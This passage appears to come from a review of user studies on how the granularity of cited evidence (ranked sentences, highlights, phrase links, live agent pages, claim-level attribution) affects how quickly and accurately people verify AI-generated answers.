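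Warren and colleagues hid the sources' names to avoid bias, and many participants objected. Some guessed at reliability from the writing style, or treated statistics as a sign of a respectable source. A short extract shown without its source could cause the same problem, even if it matches the claim precisely.

### Ranking sentences so that people can stop early

The CSIRO study used a fixed selection of paragraphs, which may be too short for some claims and too long for others. Alt and colleagues rank sentences so that people can stop when they have read enough, and a ranking's score falls with each unnecessary sentence. In their example about the album *Telos*, two sentences are enough, but the reader has to read three to get both, so the one unnecessary sentence lowers the score to 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. The measure adapts mean reciprocal rank so that a perfect ranking scores 1 even if the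 claim needs four sentences.

The researchers built a benchmark of 1,000 claims from three datasets:

| Source | Claims | Candidate sentences per claim | Sentences in the smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 400 | 12.8 | 1.3 |
| HoVer | 400 | 34.0 | 2.8 |
| WiCE | 200 | 41.8 | 2.0 |

GPT-4o averaged 0.69 when it ranked all the sentences in one pass, and 0.75 when it chose them one at a time based on those it had already chosen. The second method reached a sufficient set of sentences as early as possible for 62.9% of claims. Reasoning models can do better. On half of the benchmark, o3 averaged 0.88 and GPT-4o averaged 0.83. Every method tested still left some claims for which a person would have to read ten or more sentences.

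They then had five people with a computer science background check 100 claims. In one condition, participants read GPT-4o's ranked sentences one by one and stopped when they wished. In the other, they saw a fixed set of sentences that a language model selected.

| | Ranked sentences | Fixed selection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 94% | 74% |
| Wrong verdict | 1% | 3% |
| Undecided | 5% | 23% |
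| Sentences read, on average | 2.48 | 3.85 |
| Claims on which people read more than they needed | 10% | 35% |

Nearly all of the 20-point gain came from fewer undecided cases, so the fixed selections seem to have left out necessary evidence more often than they misled people. People with the ranking could keep reading when the first sentences were not enough, but people with a fixed selection could not. The gain could therefore have come from the good order, the ability to read more, or both. A third condition, with unranked sentences and the same freedom to continue, would have separated these effects.

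Participants stopped sensibly, reading on average only 0.6 sentences more than the minimum of 1.88. But the benchmark excludes FEVER's "not enough info" (NEI) claims, for which no sentence is sufficient. A careful reader might go through the entire list for such a claim, in which case ranking would save no time.

### Highlights that make wrong answers credible

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, prompted language models to mark the key facts in a question and the places where the answer uses them, which the interface showed as coloured highlights. The researchers asked 63 students to judge whether answers to arithmetic and reading comprehension questions were correct, with at most two minutes per answer. Some students saw the highlights, and the others saw the same answers without them. Half of the answers were wrong.

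The highlights cut the average time by about a quarter, from 62.38 to 47.26 seconds. They raised accuracy on right answers from 78.82% to 84.48%, but lowered it on wrong answers from 72.21% to 54.83%, not much better than guessing. With highlights, students were more inclined to believe an answer whether it was right or wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that highlights could still improve accuracy overall because models are usually right. In their data, highlights raise accuracy by 5.66 points when the model is right and lower it by 17.38 points when it is wrong, so they help on average only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. This average counts a missed error and a needless rejection equally, but in medicine or law a missed error usually does far more harm.

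The highlights in this study connect an answer to its question, not to a separate source. If an answer highlights the right numbers but adds them up wrongly, the highlights draw attention to the part that is correct. Links to a source document can instead draw attention to the error when the answer doesn't match that document.

*Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) tested links between summaries and their source text, using patients' medical notes. GPT-4 wrote a plain-language summary of each note, and the interface showed the two side by side. Pointing at a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note. Some summaries contained real GPT-4 hallucinations, and the researchers wrote questions that people could answer correctly only by noticing them. The 20 participants in the analysis each answered some questions with links and some without.

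| | With links | Without links |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, summaries with hallucinations | 70% | 12.5% |
| Correct answers, verified summaries | 90% | 75% |
| Average time over all questions | 1.4 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

Links produced a very large improvement on hallucinated summaries, but the improvement on verified summaries was not statistically significant. A link from a false phrase often led straight to the passage that contradicted it, and a missing link was also a warning. People were no more confident with links than without them.

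The conditions favoured the links, since a typical note was only about 300 words long and the questions targeted the errors. Medical experts who checked 159 of the links found that 129 were completely correct, 18 differed slightly in meaning from the note and 12 were wrong. Kambhamettu, Flores and Head warn that a wrong link could make a false statement look supported.

A citation to a relevant page can mislead experts too, as the audits of research agents would suggest. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians considered written cases with advice from a clinical system called CORA. The researchers paired right and wrong advice with supporting evidence, evidence that was only on the same topic, contradicting evidence or no citations. Displayed citations could lead physicians to rely on wrong advice.

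### Interactive evidence for web agents

A web agent searches sites, applies filters and compares results on a user's behalf, so its mistakes may come from its actions as well as from what it read. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) presents a tool that picks out the pages an agent relied on and reopens them live, with the agent's searches and filters in place and the key parts highlighted. If the agent searched for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit, the user can see the wrong location and correct it on the page.

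Fourteen participants each checked eight agent answers, half of them wrong. They used HANSEL for four and a standard interface with source links for the other four. Both interfaces also showed a log of the agent's steps. On tasks they completed correctly, participants took an average of 130.4 seconds with HANSEL and 167.7 with the standard interface. Accuracy was 82.1% with HANSEL and 75.0% with the standard interface, but the difference was not significant. When the agent was wrong, participants submitted the right answer in 67.9% of cases with HANSEL and 60.7% without it, a difference of two answers out of 28.

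Participants' confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 on a seven-point scale, a much clearer increase than in their accuracy. Some checked only that the agent had taken the expected steps, not whether those steps were right. Unlike the highlights in Nguyen and colleagues' study, HANSEL did not reduce accuracy, but the HANSEL study is too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

### Finer evidence in research tools

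*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detailed evidence helps researchers, who might make better use of it than crowd workers do. Twenty-six scientists and engineers at NASA edited machine-written drafts about four papers on Mars exploration. One interface showed the source passage when a participant clicked on a citation. The other, also called PaperTrail, split the answers and the papers into single claims, matched them, and flagged unsupported answer claims and omitted paper claims.

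PaperTrail's extra detail lowered participants' trust in the language model from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7, but they kept about as much of its text as they did with passage citations. On a scale where 1 means no edits, their final drafts scored 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with passage citations. Time pressure may be one reason they didn't edit more. The edit score doesn't measure whether people fixed the errors that mattered, since correcting one false number barely changes it. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use.

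Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Gradients*, had more success with 15 students, most of them doctoral or medical. Their interface breaks a cited sentence into claims and lists excerpts that support or contradict each one. Users can open an excerpt in its paper or follow its citations. The students spent ten minutes examining a claim, then rewrote it from memory to fit the evidence. An outside grader, who did not know which interface they had used, gave the rewrites an average of 4.00 with the new interface and 2.87 with a chatbot that answers questions about the papers. Students also remembered more of the evidence with the new interface (51.3% versus 17.3%), but the researchers had chosen the test items from that interface.

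The wording of an answer also affects how long it takes to check. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, produced answers ranging from direct quotations to free rewriting, all based on the same source quotes. People took up to three times as long to verify the cited information when answers moved further from the sources' wording, although they found such answers more useful. A sentence that combines and rephrases several quotes takes work to check even if every citation is short and correct. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, found that checking was easier when parts of a generated text were linked directly to fields in a data table.

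### Which comparisons isolate granularity

Four of the studies report both checking time and separate results for right and wrong answers, or give enough data to calculate them. Each cell below lists the figure for the more precise evidence first.

| Study | Comparison | Time | Right answers judged correctly | Wrong answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irons and colleagues | Three paragraphs or full article | 33.0 or 45.8 s | 84% or 91% | 81% or 74% |
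| Kambhamettu and colleagues, *Traceable Text* | Phrase links or plain source text | 1.4 or 2.5 min | 90% or 75% | 70% or 12.5% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Highlights or none | 47.3 or 62.4 s | 84% or 79% | 55% or 72% |
| Zhang and colleagues, *HANSEL* | Live evidence pages or source links | 130 or 168 s | 96% or 89% | 68% or 61% |

More precise evidence reduced checking time by 22% to 44% in all four cases. Its effect on how well people caught errors ranged from a large improvement to a large decline, so faster checking does not indicate more accurate checking.

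Only the CSIRO study directly varies the amount of source text, and it compares paragraphs with an article, not with sentences. The medical notes experiment comes next closest, because both groups had the same note and only the links differed. Nguyen and colleagues also changed just one thing, but their highlights point to the question. HANSEL, PaperTrail and the interface for examining claims each changed the selection, layout and interaction together, so their results apply to each design as a whole. None of these studies gave people the same answers with a sentence, a paragraph and a full document as evidence, a comparison that Wang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins made with models.

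Several of the samples are also very small, with five people in the ranking study and 14 in the HANSEL study. The participants knew their task was to check answers, and in three of the four studies in the table at least 30% of the answers were wrong. People who use an AI tool for everyday questions have less reason to suspect an error and may never open the evidence, in which case the time savings don't apply to them.
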